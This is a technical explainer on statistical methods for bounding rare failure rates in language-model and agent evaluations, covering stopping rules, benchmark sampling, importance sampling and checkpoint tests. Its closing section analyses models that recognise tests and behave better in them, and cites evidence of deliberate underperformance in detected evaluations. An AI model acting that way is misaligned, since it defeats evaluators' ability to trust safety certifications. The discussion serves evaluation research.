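Group-sequential tests and confidence sequences treat trials as a stream of draws from one source, each already labeled. But a language-model evaluation usually starts from a finite list of prompts, often sorted by topic, and some labels may arrive days after the responses. A stopping rule's error guarantee can hold only if the evaluator first settles the order of the prompts, what counts as a trial, the version of the system and the timing of the labels.

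### What to arrange before the first look

Suppose a benchmark has 8,000 prompts, sorted into 20 topics of 400. A model fails on 4% of prompts in the last topic and never elsewhere, so its overall failure rate is 0.2%, twice the tolerated 0.1%. If the prompts are run in order, this model always passes the earlier plan, which certifies a system after 4,000 trials without a failure, because the first 4,000 prompts cover only the first ten topics. If the evaluator shuffles the prompts, the model passes at 4,000 trials only 0.03% of the time. Giving every topic the same share of each batch would also work, since differences in failure rate between topics then only make a batch without failures less likely.

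The order of the prompts also affects when a test stops. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that ends an evaluation once its estimate is precise enough. On responses scored from 0 to 10, the tool would have saved 57% to 92% of trials in the original order, but 96% to 97% when Pilditch replayed the same results in shuffled orders. AISI's *Optimal stopping* calls random order the main practical requirement. Inspect, AISI's evaluation software, can shuffle the prompts but does not by default.

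A sequential test, like a fixed one, should count each prompt, with all its responses, as one observation. Suppose 0.1% of prompts always fail, the rest never do, and the evaluator collects ten responses to each prompt. A bet on no failures that counts single responses reaches its limit after 2,995 clean responses, which takes only 300 prompts. The probability that this system completes 300 prompts without a failure, and is therefore falsely certified, is 74% instead of the intended 5%.

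The system must stay the same throughout the test. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines an agent as the combination of its prompt, tools, control logic and language model, including the model's version and sampling settings. A change to any of these creates a new system with its own failure rate. Bhardwaj gives the example of an agent that routes 93% of support tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after the provider updated the model without notice. An evaluator should therefore request a fixed model version and record which version answered each prompt.

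Labels must be complete at each look because failures often take longest to label. Suppose a judge clears most outputs at once and sends the rest to human reviewers. With a false-positive rate of 1%, about 40 false positives from the first 4,000 outputs are waiting for review, along with every true failure the judge caught. An evaluator who counts only finished labels will find no failures, whatever the true rate. The evaluator has to wait for the reviewers or count every pending flag as a failure.

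### Sampling from a finite benchmark

In a finite benchmark, unlike an endless stream, each clean trial raises the chance that the next one fails, because the evaluator uses each prompt only once. If 3 of 3,000 prompts would produce a failure and the first 1,500 are clean, all three must be in the remaining half, so the chance of failure on the next prompt has doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%.

If D of N prompts would produce a failure, the probability that a random sample of n prompts contains none of them is

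$$\binom{N-D}{n}\bigg/\binom{N}{n}\approx\left(1-\frac nN\right)^D.$$

Setting this to 5% gives the number of clean prompts the evaluator needs before concluding that fewer than 0.1% of responses in the full run would be failures. The last column assumes that the evaluator finishes the benchmark without a failure and that the benchmark's prompts are independent draws from a larger population.

| Prompts in the benchmark | Clean prompts needed for the claim about the full run | Upper bound for the population after a clean full run |
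|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 1,895 | 0.10% |
| 5,000 | 2,253 | 0.060% |
| 10,000 | 2,588 | 0.030% |
| Endless stream | 2,995 | not applicable |

The savings apply only to predicting the result of the full run. Finishing a benchmark of 1,000 prompts shows exactly how many of the recorded responses were failures, but the population rate could still be almost 0.3%. The average failure rate on those same prompts could also be that high, since the model might answer differently next time. If experts picked the prompts, the last column does not apply, because the benchmark is not a random sample.

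### Choosing which outputs to label

*CELEUS* (2026) describes a method that combines sampling without replacement with betting. A small model first predicts a score $\tilde\ell_j$ for every output in the benchmark, such as 1 for an expected error and 0 otherwise. The evaluator then labels outputs one at a time and is more likely to pick those whose predictions look unreliable. If output i has probability q of being next and its true score is $\ell_i$, the evaluator calculates

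$$\hat S=\frac1N\left(\sum_{\text{labelled}}\ell_j+\sum_{\text{unlabelled}}\tilde\ell_j\right)+\frac{\ell_i-\tilde\ell_i}{Nq}.$$

The first part fills in the missing labels with predictions. Both sums use the labels available before the new one. The last term corrects the predictions and gives more weight to outputs that were unlikely to be picked. The expected value of the result is the benchmark's true average score, however bad the predictions are, so the evaluator can bet on it as in an ordinary confidence sequence.

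The *CELEUS* experiments used tests of sentiment, news topics and general knowledge with 68,221 to 127,600 questions. The evaluator stopped when a 95% interval for the population error rate was 5 percentage points wide. This took between 3,156 and 5,840 labels, 54% to 62% fewer than betting with plain random sampling and no predictions. In a simulation, an older method, Cer-Eval, missed the true value 16.1% of the time, although its nominal error was 5%, because it used the same results to group the questions and to calculate the interval. *CELEUS* missed it 2.1% of the time. The method saves only labels, because it requires the tested model's answers to every question before labelling starts, so it wouldn't shorten an evaluation in which running the agent takes most of the time.

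The method is unsuitable for rare failures because of how it moves from the benchmark to the population. It widens the interval on each side by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha_2)}{2N}},$$

where $\alpha_2$ is the share of the error allowance reserved for this step, 2.5% in the experiments. For the benchmark with 68,221 questions, this adds 0.57 percentage points, even if the evaluator labels every answer and finds no errors. The exact 95% upper bound for that result would be 0.0044%, about 130 times lower. Reducing the addition to 0.1 percentage points would take a benchmark of 2.2 million questions. The formula has to hold for any error rate, so it gains nothing from errors being rare.

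Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use earlier models' results on the same questions to decide which questions to ask next. Their simulations include a model with an average failure rate of about 1.4% on 500 questions. Plain random sampling was often as good as the more complex rules. With betting intervals, random sampling was much better than a rule designed to maximize the growth of the betting wealth, even though that rule was given the true success probabilities.

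Uneven sampling performs poorly here because it restricts the bets. Results from questions with a low chance of selection get a large weight, so the gambler has to bet less to avoid a negative balance. For a nearly perfect model, the largest permitted bet against a higher failure rate is about 1/2 under uniform sampling, but only about 1/11 if one question's chance of selection is a tenth of what it would be under uniform sampling.

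The guarantee covers only the accuracy on the 500 questions, not on a wider population of questions. Hsu and Shekhar warn that the version they ran, which checks only a grid of candidate rates, is not in general a valid confidence sequence. Their narrowest target was 5 percentage points, more than three times the failure rate of the nearly perfect model.

### Audits and regression tests

An auditor looking for the worst failures has good reason to choose each case based on earlier results. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, allow this by testing whether every sufficiently large group of inputs meets a required success rate, instead of estimating an average rate. Before each trial, the auditor chooses a group, draws a random case from it and bets that the group's success rate is below the required rate.

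Suppose the required success rate is 90% and the auditor bets on 70%. Each failure triples the auditor's money and each success multiplies it by 0.78. Starting from 1, three failures in a row take it above 20, and the auditor concludes that the system does not meet the requirement. The auditor may change groups or stop at any time without raising the error above 5%. In the paper's experiments, some audits reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations.

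A system passes when the evidence contradicts a second hypothesis, that the auditor's strategy will settle on failing groups within a set budget. Passing therefore shows only that this strategy did not work. It supports a claim about all groups only if the auditor would eventually find any failing group that exists. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues warn against making such claims when the auditor is weak. Small audits also provide little evidence about low failure rates, because bounding them takes thousands of trials without a failure, even for a single group.

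AgentAssay tests whether a changed agent has become worse. It returns a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive, and uses Wald's sequential test to stop early. Bhardwaj estimates that a fixed test needs about 100 trials to detect a fall of 10 percentage points in the success rate, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the fall. At $5 to $15 per trial, testing 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000. In experiments with five models and three scenarios, totaling 7,605 trials, the sequential test reduced the number of trials needed by 78%.

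These savings apply to large changes. A hundred clean trials give an upper bound of 3.0%, so the test could easily miss a rise in the failure rate from 0.05% to 1%. AgentAssay also compares patterns of behaviour, such as which tools the agent uses. In one experiment, this comparison detected 86% of changes, while pass-or-fail results detected none. A changed pattern is a reason to test further, but it does not show whether failures have become more common.

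### Why a precise estimate is not a certificate

A common stopping rule ends the test when the interval is narrow enough. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) combines sequential testing with such rules, including one that stops the test when more data would bring little improvement. On a leaderboard for models that process images and text, this reduced computing costs by 80% while allowing an interval 2.5 percentage points wide. An interval of that width is narrow enough to rank models whose scores differ by several points, but it is 25 times a tolerated failure rate of 0.1%.

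In a run with no failures, a width rule stops very early. With the Wald interval, it would stop after the first trial, because the interval would already have zero width. The table uses the two-sided 95% exact interval instead. The last column gives the chance that a system with a 0.5% failure rate produces no failures before the rule stops the test.

| Stop when the interval is narrower than | Clean trials | One-sided 95% upper bound | Chance of no failures at a rate of 0.5% |
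|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 72 | 4.1% | 70% |
| 2.5 percentage points | 146 | 2.0% | 48% |
| 1 percentage point | 368 | 0.81% | 16% |
| 0.1 percentage points | 3,688 | 0.081% | below 0.001% |

Requiring a narrower interval does not by itself control false certification. Suppose the evaluator stops when the exact interval is narrower than 0.11 percentage points, then certifies the system if the ordinary one-sided bound is below 0.1%. The system passes after about 3,350 trials with no failures, 5,040 with one or 6,350 with two. As with uncorrected looks, a system that fails at exactly the tolerated rate of 0.1% has three chances to pass, and it passes 7.6% of the time.

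By default, optstop stops when a 97% Bayesian interval is narrower than 5 percentage points, or when its width has stopped shrinking. Pilditch tested it in nine settings, each with about 200 prompts and ten runs per prompt. It would have removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials, and its estimates differed from those of the full runs by 0.6 percentage points on average. A difference of that size hardly matters for a benchmark score, but it is six times a tolerated failure rate of 0.1%. The lowest success rate in these settings was about 5%.

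The tool guarantees a narrow interval but no particular coverage. In simulations with 20 to 100 prompts, its 94% intervals contained the true population rate only about 80% of the time. This is probably because they estimate the average over the prompts tested so far and omit the variation from the choice of prompts. Runs of the same prompt had a simulated correlation of 0.09, which gives the population estimate twice the variance that such an interval allows for and implies coverage of about 82%.

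When the true rate was exactly zero, coverage was 0%, because the statistical model restricts each prompt's rate to between 0.25% and 99.75%, so its interval can never include zero. For the same reason, the upper bound could not fall below 0.25%, no matter how many trials ran without a failure.

Pilditch recognises the danger of stopping before a rare event has occurred, so when the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. In a simulation with a nominal success rate of 1%, the tool stopped after 120 trials without this safeguard and estimated 2.7%, although the observed rate in the full data was 0.65%. With the safeguard, it stopped after 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. But this simulation applied the safeguard to all estimates below 10%. Under the default limit of 1%, an estimate of 2.7% would apparently not have activated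 it, and the test would still have stopped after 120 trials.

The safeguard in optstop also works only when the average score is near zero, because it exists to catch rare successes at dangerous tasks. If an evaluator scores each safe response as 1 and failures are rare, the average will be near 100% and the safeguard will never activate. Scoring each failure as 1 avoids this. AISI recommends trying the tool first on a completed evaluation, or in a mode that runs every trial and reports where it would have stopped. If failures are rare, the full run has to be large enough to contain some.

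### Many categories at once

Evaluators often want a separate bound for each category of harm. If a test gives 20 independent 95% bounds, the chance that at least one is too low can be as high as 64%. To make all m bounds hold together with 95% confidence, the evaluator can divide the permitted 5% equally among them. With n clean trials in each category, the bound for each is then

$$1-\left(\frac{0.05}{m}\right)^{1/n}\approx\frac{3.0+\ln m}{n}.$$

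When no failures occur in n trials per category, a Bonferroni correction for 20 categories raises the 95% upper bound on each category's failure rate from 3.0/n to 6.0/n. Certifying every category against a tolerated rate of 0.1% then takes 5,989 trials without a failure in each, or about 120,000 in total. The bound grows slowly with the number of categories, reaching 7.6/n for 100. The correction doesn't require the categories to be independent.

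The evaluator can divide the permitted error unequally among the categories, but has to choose the shares before seeing the results. If one category is especially dangerous, the evaluator could give it half of the permitted error and divide the rest equally among the other 19. The bound for that category would then be 3.7/n, and the bound for each of the others would be 6.6/n.

No correction is necessary if the evaluator certifies the system only when every category passes. A system with one unacceptable category can pass only if the test for that category makes an error, which happens at most 5% of the time. However, good systems seldom pass. With 2,995 trials in each of 20 categories and no failures allowed, a system with a failure rate of 0.01% in every category passes all the tests only 0.25% of the time. To pass such systems more often, the evaluator would have to run more trials and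 allow some failures in each category.

Software that stops testing each category separately does not automatically correct for running many tests. For example, optstop stops testing each combination of model and task when the interval for that combination is narrow enough. If AgentAssay's 50 scenarios are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm probability, a team testing an unchanged agent would get at least one false alarm 92% of the time.

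### Retesting until a version passes

When a model fails a certification test, its developers usually change it and try again. They may also test several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training, and release one that passes. Suppose every version has a failure rate exactly at the tolerated rate and takes a fresh test with a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one version passes is then 23% with five versions, 40% with ten and 64% with 20. The procedure that chooses the released version therefore has a higher error probability than the 5% stated for each test.

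Repeated testing does the most harm when the versions' failure rates are only slightly above the tolerated rate. If each version fails at twice the tolerated rate, a zero-failure test passes it 0.25% of the time, and ten attempts raise the chance of at least one pass to only about 2.5%. Forbidding retests would be a poor remedy, because retesting also allows versions that have really improved to pass.

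If the developer can name a maximum number of versions in advance, the evaluator can divide the 5% equally among them. Without a maximum, the evaluator can allow version i an error of

$$\alpha_i=\frac{0.05}{i(i+1)}.$$

These allowances add up to 5% however many versions follow. The table gives the number of clean trials each version needs for a tolerated rate of 0.1%.

| Version | No correction | Equal shares for ten versions | Decreasing shares, no maximum |
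|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,995 | 5,296 | 3,688 |
| 2 | 2,995 | 5,296 | 4,786 |
| 3 | 2,995 | 5,296 | 5,478 |
| 10 | 2,995 | 5,296 | 7,693 |

Giving each later version a smaller share of the error budget favours a developer who expects to pass early. The same budget works for betting tests, where the wealth must reach $1/\alpha_i$ instead of 20, so the threshold is 40 for the first version and 120 for the second. The evaluator has to count every version tested, including those the developer withdrew after a bad start.

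An error budget cannot correct for reusing the same prompts. Suppose a version fails on 3 of 3,000 prompts, and the developer trains the next version to handle those three. The new version may pass all 3,000 but still fail on about 1 in 1,000 other prompts. The bound on the population failure rate assumes that the system was fixed before the evaluator drew the prompts, as *CELEUS* states. Each new version therefore needs prompts that the developer has not seen, and the evaluator should keep enough in reserve for several attempts.

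## When the tested inputs differ from those met in use

A bound computed from fresh prompts is valid for the population they come from, but users may send the system other kinds of prompts. Suppose a chatbot answers 3,000 random English prompts without a failure, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.10% on its failure rate. If 5% of users' prompts are in Welsh and the chatbot fails on all of them, its failure rate in use is at least 5%. Even a test with three million English prompts could have found no failures.

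Kaur argues in general form that a test with no failures places no limit on the failure rate in use unless some further assumption links the tested inputs to those met in use. All the failures may lie in a group of inputs that hardly ever occurs in the test but makes up almost all of use.

### The weight bound

Let P(x) be the probability of input x in use, Q(x) its probability in the test, and h(x) the probability that the system fails on it. The two failure rates are

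$$p_{\text{use}}=\sum_x P(x)\,h(x),\qquad p_{\text{test}}=\sum_x Q(x)\,h(x).$$

Suppose no input is more than W times as common in use as in the test, so that P(x) ≤ W Q(x) for every x. Each term of the first sum is then at most W times the matching term of the second, so $p_{\text{use}}\le W\,p_{\text{test}}$. After n clean trials the upper bound on the failure rate in the test is about 3/n, which gives

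$$p_{\text{use}}\le\frac{3W}{n}.$$

Certifying a tolerated rate of 0.1% with W = 10 therefore takes 29,956 trials without a failure, about ten times as many as a test on inputs drawn from use. If some trials fail, the evaluator multiplies the exact upper bound for that number of failures by W. W cannot be less than 1, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. Without more information the bound cannot be much lower, since all the failures might lie among the inputs that are W times as common in use as in the test.

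Nobody knows the probability of every prompt, but an evaluator may know how common certain categories are. Suppose a support chatbot's test has 80% billing questions and 20% technical ones, while its users ask both equally often. If the test questions within each category are like the real ones, W is 50/20 = 2.5, and 3,000 trials without a failure give an upper bound of 0.25%.

A category missing from the test makes W infinite. The evaluator can still get a bound by assuming that the system always fails on inputs from such categories. If these inputs make up a share δ of use, the bound becomes δ + 3W/n, with W calculated over the tested categories only. If 0.5% of the chatbot's questions are in untested languages, its bound rises to 0.75%, and further trials on the same categories cannot bring it below 0.5%.

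The shares have to come from records of real use, and they change over time. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) studies this drift in prompts that people sent to a deployed model, with experiments on 81 fine-tuned models and 57,600 evaluation prompts. A certificate that relies on W must be renewed when use moves outside the assumed limit.

### How far benchmarks are from ordinary traffic

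Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, by the words that prompts share and by a neural network's numerical representation of their meaning. Prompts within the same benchmark had an average similarity of 0.18 or 0.19, depending on the measure, but their similarity to the users' queries was only about 0.06. The two benchmarks were about as different from each other as from the users' queries, so using both does not cover the range of real prompts.

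Kaur notes that this result is limited because LMSYS-Chat-1M records mostly ordinary use, whereas a safety benchmark is supposed to resemble deliberate misuse. The benchmarks could be far from ordinary queries and still be close to real attacks. Testing that would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one.

W also cannot be calculated from an average similarity, because it depends on the single worst ratio. Two sets of prompts can be nearly identical on average even if one lacks a category that causes every failure.

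### Importance sampling

So far the mismatch between test and use has only weakened the bound. Importance sampling creates a mismatch on purpose. The evaluator tests failure-prone inputs more often than they occur in use, then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. The method follows from multiplying and dividing each term of the failure rate by Q(x):

$$p_{\text{use}}=\sum_x Q(x)\,h(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

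This is the average, over inputs drawn from Q, of the failure probability times the weight w(x) = P(x)/Q(x). The estimate from n trials is therefore

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i\,w(x_i),$$

where $F_i$ is 1 if trial i fails and 0 otherwise. It is unbiased as long as Q gives some probability to every input that occurs in use and can cause a failure.

Suppose 1% of requests in use are risky, and the system fails on 5% of these and on 1 in 100,000 of the ordinary requests. Its failure rate in use is then 0.051%, so a direct test with 2,000 requests would produce about one failure. The evaluator instead draws each request with equal probability from the risky group or the ordinary one. A risky request then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and an ordinary one has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98.

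A typical result is 50 failures among 1,000 risky requests and none among 1,000 ordinary ones, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.02 / 2,000, or 0.05%. The standard error is 0.012 percentage points, compared with 0.050 for the direct test. The direct test would need 17 times as many trials to be as precise.

The estimate is less reliable than it looks, because a single failure among the ordinary requests would triple it, adding 0.099 percentage points. Failures on ordinary requests make up only 2% of failures in use but account for two thirds of the estimate's variance.

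### Bounds for weighted failures

The exact binomial interval gives every failure equal weight. It can bound the failure rate in the test, but the same number of failures can imply very different rates in use, depending on which inputs failed. Many analysts therefore use a normal approximation, which estimates the variance from the weighted results. For the 50 failures above, this approximation gives a 95% upper bound of 0.061%.

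This bound is not guaranteed to hold. If the system failed on 0.1% of ordinary requests, its failure rate in use would be 0.15%. A test with 1,000 ordinary requests would show no failures among them 37% of the time, and the normal approximation would then give a bound far below the true rate.

At least two methods from earlier sections do give a guarantee. One puts an exact 97.5% upper bound on each group's failure rate and weights the two bounds by the groups' shares of use. The bounds are 6.5% for risky requests and 0.37% for ordinary ones, so the combined bound is 0.43%. The other is the betting method for scores between 0 and 1. Dividing every weighted result by the largest weight, 1.98, keeps the results in that range. Betting on no failures then gives an upper bound of 0.35%.

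Both guaranteed bounds are higher than the 0.24% from a direct test with one failure in 2,000 trials. As in audits that concentrate on suspicious outputs, the bounds must allow for failures among the ordinary requests, which received only half the trials. With no failures, the bound is again 3W/n. Since W is at least 1, reweighting cannot shorten a zero-failure certification test.

The evaluator can at least keep W small by defensive sampling, which means drawing a share λ of the test inputs from their distribution in use. Each input's probability in the test is then at least λ times its probability in use, so no weight exceeds 1/λ.

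### The "five nines" study

The estimate has the smallest variance when Q(x) is proportional to $P(x)\sqrt{h(x)}$. In the example, that would mean drawing 42% of requests from the risky group. But an evaluator rarely knows h(x) before the test and has to learn where failures occur.

Kim, Gu and colleagues do this automatically in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (ICML 2026). "Five nines" means a success rate of 99.999%, or one failure in 100,000. They took nine templates for school mathematics problems and varied the names and numbers to create about 100,000 versions of each. A trial failed if the majority of several answers to one version was wrong.

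The failures were highly concentrated. In one template, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, involved the fraction 2/7. The researchers exploited this with the cross-entropy method, which starts with every name and number equally likely, tests a batch of problems, and raises the probability of the values that appear in failures. After ten rounds, they added defensive sampling and used the resulting distribution for importance sampling.

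The savings in trials ranged from none to a factor of 156, and most settings needed fewer than half as many trials as uniform sampling for an interval of the same width. The largest saving was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on a template where 81% of failures involved one number. This saving required a majority vote over 16 answers, which leaves mainly systematic errors, and it nearly disappeared with four answers. On another template, the method distinguished three models whose failure rates ranged from 0.025% to 0.061%.

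These results are estimates with 99% intervals from the normal approximation. Kim and colleagues checked the intervals by repeating each test 100 times and reported only settings where at least 98 of the intervals contained the reference rate. An interval with a true coverage of 97% would pass this check 42% of the time. The check can't be done in a real evaluation because nobody knows the true rate.

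The method also learns nothing until it finds a failure. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, ten rounds of 1,000 problems will usually produce no failures. The paper's precise estimates are for rates of roughly 0.01% or more, at least ten times the five-nines rate. Where a million trials produced no failures, the researchers used the exact interval, whose upper limit is 0.00053%.

The weights are correct because the distribution P is defined as a uniform choice among the versions of a template. For real traffic, an evaluator would have to estimate the weights from records, and the estimate would omit any category missing from those records.

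### Estimating rates too low to sample

The weights are easier to calculate when the randomness comes from the model's own output, because the model supplies the probability of every token. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used this in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* to study how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. They repeatedly cut a story short, generated a new ending and accepted or rejected the change, with a preference for difficult text. They then combined samples generated with different strengths of this preference and reweighted them. The error bars come from resampling the results, so this too is an estimate.

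Much of this work goes back to *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). They studied how to estimate the probability of a model output too rare for random sampling, given a precisely defined input distribution. On small models, they compared importance sampling with a method that fits a probability distribution to the model's internal scores and extrapolates it. Importance sampling did better, and both beat random sampling.

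Multilevel splitting takes a different approach and breaks one rare event into several more common ones. The evaluator needs a score that shows how close a run is to failure, with rising levels $L_1<L_2<\dots<L_K$, where reaching the last level means failure. The failure probability is then a product:

$$p=P(\text{reach }L_1)\times P(\text{reach }L_2\mid L_1)\times\dots\times P(\text{reach }L_K\mid L_{K-1}).$$

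At each level, the evaluator discards the runs that fall short, copies the others and changes the copies slightly before trying the next level. If there are five levels and a tenth of the runs at each level reach the next, the failure rate is one in 100,000. In the ideal case, 1,000 independent runs per level estimate this rate with a relative standard error of about 21%. A direct test would need about 2.2 million runs for the same precision, and with the same total of 5,000 runs it would probably find no failures.

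It is hard to make small changes to text, so Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). They tested models with one, two and four layers on events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Earlier researchers had measured the reference values with 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. Importance sampling often found no instance of the rarest events and estimated their probability as zero. Splitting usually had less bias than extrapolation, which tended to overestimate. However, splitting's errors varied more from one event to another, and extrapolation did better on measures that penalise underestimates heavily.

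The poor results for importance sampling seem to conflict with Wu and Hilton's, perhaps partly because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities before scoring them. An evaluator who does not know the failure rate cannot make that adjustment. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as risk estimation and say it does not certify safety. The method relies on a fitted distribution of activations, and some of the activations it explores may not correspond to any real text.

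### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the fact that a prompt can have a measurable probability of causing a failure even if no sampled response fails. They calculate this probability for each test prompt and look at how its highest values grow with the number of prompts. Let Q(n) now be the failure probability that one prompt in n exceeds. Their method assumes that, for large n,

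$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-c},$$

and estimates the constants C and c from the ten riskiest test prompts.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability above $10^{-8}$, and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-6}$. The negative exponent shrinks from 8 to 6, so a tenfold increase in rarity multiplies it by 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more gives 3.4, so the forecast is that one prompt in 100,000 has a failure probability above about 0.04%. If the value for one prompt in 1,000 had been $10^{-6.5}$, the forecast probability would be about one-eighth as large.

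The researchers tested four Claude models on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts, was too low 72% of the time.

Forecasts of this kind can warn a developer before any failure occurs, but their error has no guaranteed bound. A test set can also miss the extreme prompts. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, so their method extends test results to a larger number of similar prompts but does not correct for a change in the distribution.

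### Proven lower bounds

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates a lower bound on the failure rate for one fixed prompt. It treats the possible responses as a tree that branches at every token, where the probability of a partial response is the product of the token probabilities along its branch. Once a partial response is harmful, every continuation of it counts as harmful, so the total probability of the separate harmful branches found so far cannot exceed the true failure rate.

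The search uses the model's activations to choose branches that look likely to lead to harm. If the activations are a poor guide, the search finds less, but the bound is still valid. Unlike a confidence interval, the bound has no sampling error. It does depend on the judge, which in several of the experiments was a simple keyword list.

With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, the method found lower bounds as high as about one in a million when ordinary sampling found no failures. The exact upper bounds from the same budget were between about 4% and 28%. A positive lower bound proves that the model can fail on a prompt, and a bound above the tolerated rate shows that the model fails too often on that prompt. A lower bound cannot certify the model, because the unexplored branches might contain many more failures. Nazeri and colleagues use Clopper-Pearson for upper bounds.

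| Method | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight bound | failure rate in use | guaranteed upper bound if W is correct |
| Importance sampling with a normal interval | failure rate over a known distribution | estimate |
| Importance sampling with a betting or group-by-group bound | failure rate over a known distribution | guaranteed upper bound |
| Multilevel splitting on activations | probability of a specified output | estimate |
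| Tail extrapolation | highest risk among many future prompts | estimate |
| Tree search | failure rate on one prompt | guaranteed lower bound |

### Heavy use

Even if the test inputs match those met in use, a system may run far more often in use than it did in the test. If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in N uses is $1-(1-p)^N$. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on this chance is $1-0.05^{N/n}$. When N = n, the bound is 95%, so a clean test rules out very little about the next n uses. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 298 clean trials for every planned use, or 298 million for a million uses. Without independence, the chance of at least one failure is still at most Np.

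Kim and colleagues cite an OpenAI result that GPT-5.2 Thinking avoided violations in 99.9441% of cases on internal safety benchmarks. They convert the remaining 0.0559% into more than 500 failures per million queries. This estimate applies to ordinary use only if users' queries resemble those in the benchmarks. If OpenAI chose unusually difficult requests, the rate in ordinary use would be lower.

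### Long agent runs and clean checkpoints

Risk also accumulates within a single run. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of failure at every step, whatever happened before, a run of 200 steps fails 18% of the time. Testing complete runs measures this accumulated risk but can be expensive, so evaluators sometimes start the agent from prepared checkpoints partway through a run.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculate what such tests can prove about a dangerous task with several milestones. The event to bound is the agent's success at the whole task. Suppose there are k milestones, the agent makes B attempts in total, and $p_i$ is its chance of passing milestone i in one attempt. If every failed attempt sends it back to the start, it needs k successes in a row. Such a sequence can end at B − k + 1 different attempts, so

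$$P(\text{task completed})\le(B-k+1)\,p_1p_2\cdots p_k.$$

If the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt, the successes can fall on any k of the B attempts. The factor B − k + 1 then becomes $\binom Bk$, which grows much faster.

The researchers apply this to a published test of two Gemini models, in which each model failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. At 97.5% confidence, the largest product of the four probabilities is 0.006%, reached when each is 8.8%. The chance of completing the task therefore stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start. A computer-assisted calculation raises this limit to 185 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is 10 attempts.

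The difference grows with the number of attempts. To keep the chance of completion below 0.01% over a million attempts, an evaluator would need about 1,200 clean checkpoint trials if failures erase all progress, and about 16 million if they erase none.

Forty clean checkpoint trials can show that a complete run without a failed attempt has a probability below 0.006%, but only if we assume that the chance of passing a milestone in use never exceeds the chance from the prepared checkpoint, whatever has happened earlier in the run. The checkpoint trials cannot test this assumption. Showing the same bound directly would take about 61,000 clean runs.

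A shared cause can break this assumption. Suppose 8.8% of users know a trick that makes the agent pass every milestone, and it never passes one otherwise. If every test uses a new user, each milestone has a success rate of 8.8%. But the agent also completes the whole task for 8.8% of users, about 1,500 times the rate obtained by multiplying the milestone success rates. The calculation also excludes shortcuts that skip a milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work in which milestone-based estimates understated how often agents completed whole tasks. Their guarantee therefore applies to use only if the assumption holds.

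### Models that recognise a test

The weight bound uses the same h(x) for test and use, so it assumes that the system treats a given request the same way in both. A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them violates this assumption, even if every test prompt is a copy of a real one. If the signs of a test count as part of the input, no input met in use appears in the test, so W is infinite.

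Suppose the model recognises a share d of tests as tests and never fails in those, while in the rest it fails as often as in use. The test then misses failures like a judge with sensitivity 1 − d, so the upper bound on the failure rate in use after n clean trials is $3/((1-d)\,n)$. With 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 1% if the model recognises 90% of tests and 10% if it recognises 99%. If it recognises all of them, no number of clean trials gives a bound below 100%. The formula also assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise every prompt. If it is more likely to recognise the prompts that would make it fail, the evaluator has to set d to the recognition rate for those prompts.

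More trials cannot distinguish a safe model from one that behaves safely only in tests, because both pass every trial. Suppose an evaluator initially assigns a 60% probability to the model being safe, 39% to it failing in tests as well as in use, and 1% to it failing only in use. A long series of trials without a failure practically rules out the second possibility. The probability that the model fails only in use then rises from 1% to 1.6%, and further trials without a failure leave it there.

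Kaur cites evidence that models can deliberately underperform in evaluations they detect. Kaur notes that adding other kinds of test may then provide little extra evidence, because if the model recognises them all, the results all reflect the same decision to behave well. Measuring a test's power on a model known to have a dangerous capability can also mislead, Kaur adds, because that model may show the capability while the new one hides it.

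Evaluators can make tests harder for the model to recognise, but a result with no failures does not show whether they succeeded. Scoring a random sample of real use avoids this problem if the model behaves the same whether or not anyone is monitoring it. The exact bound then applies to the failure rate in the period sampled, although any failures found in the sample have already reached users.
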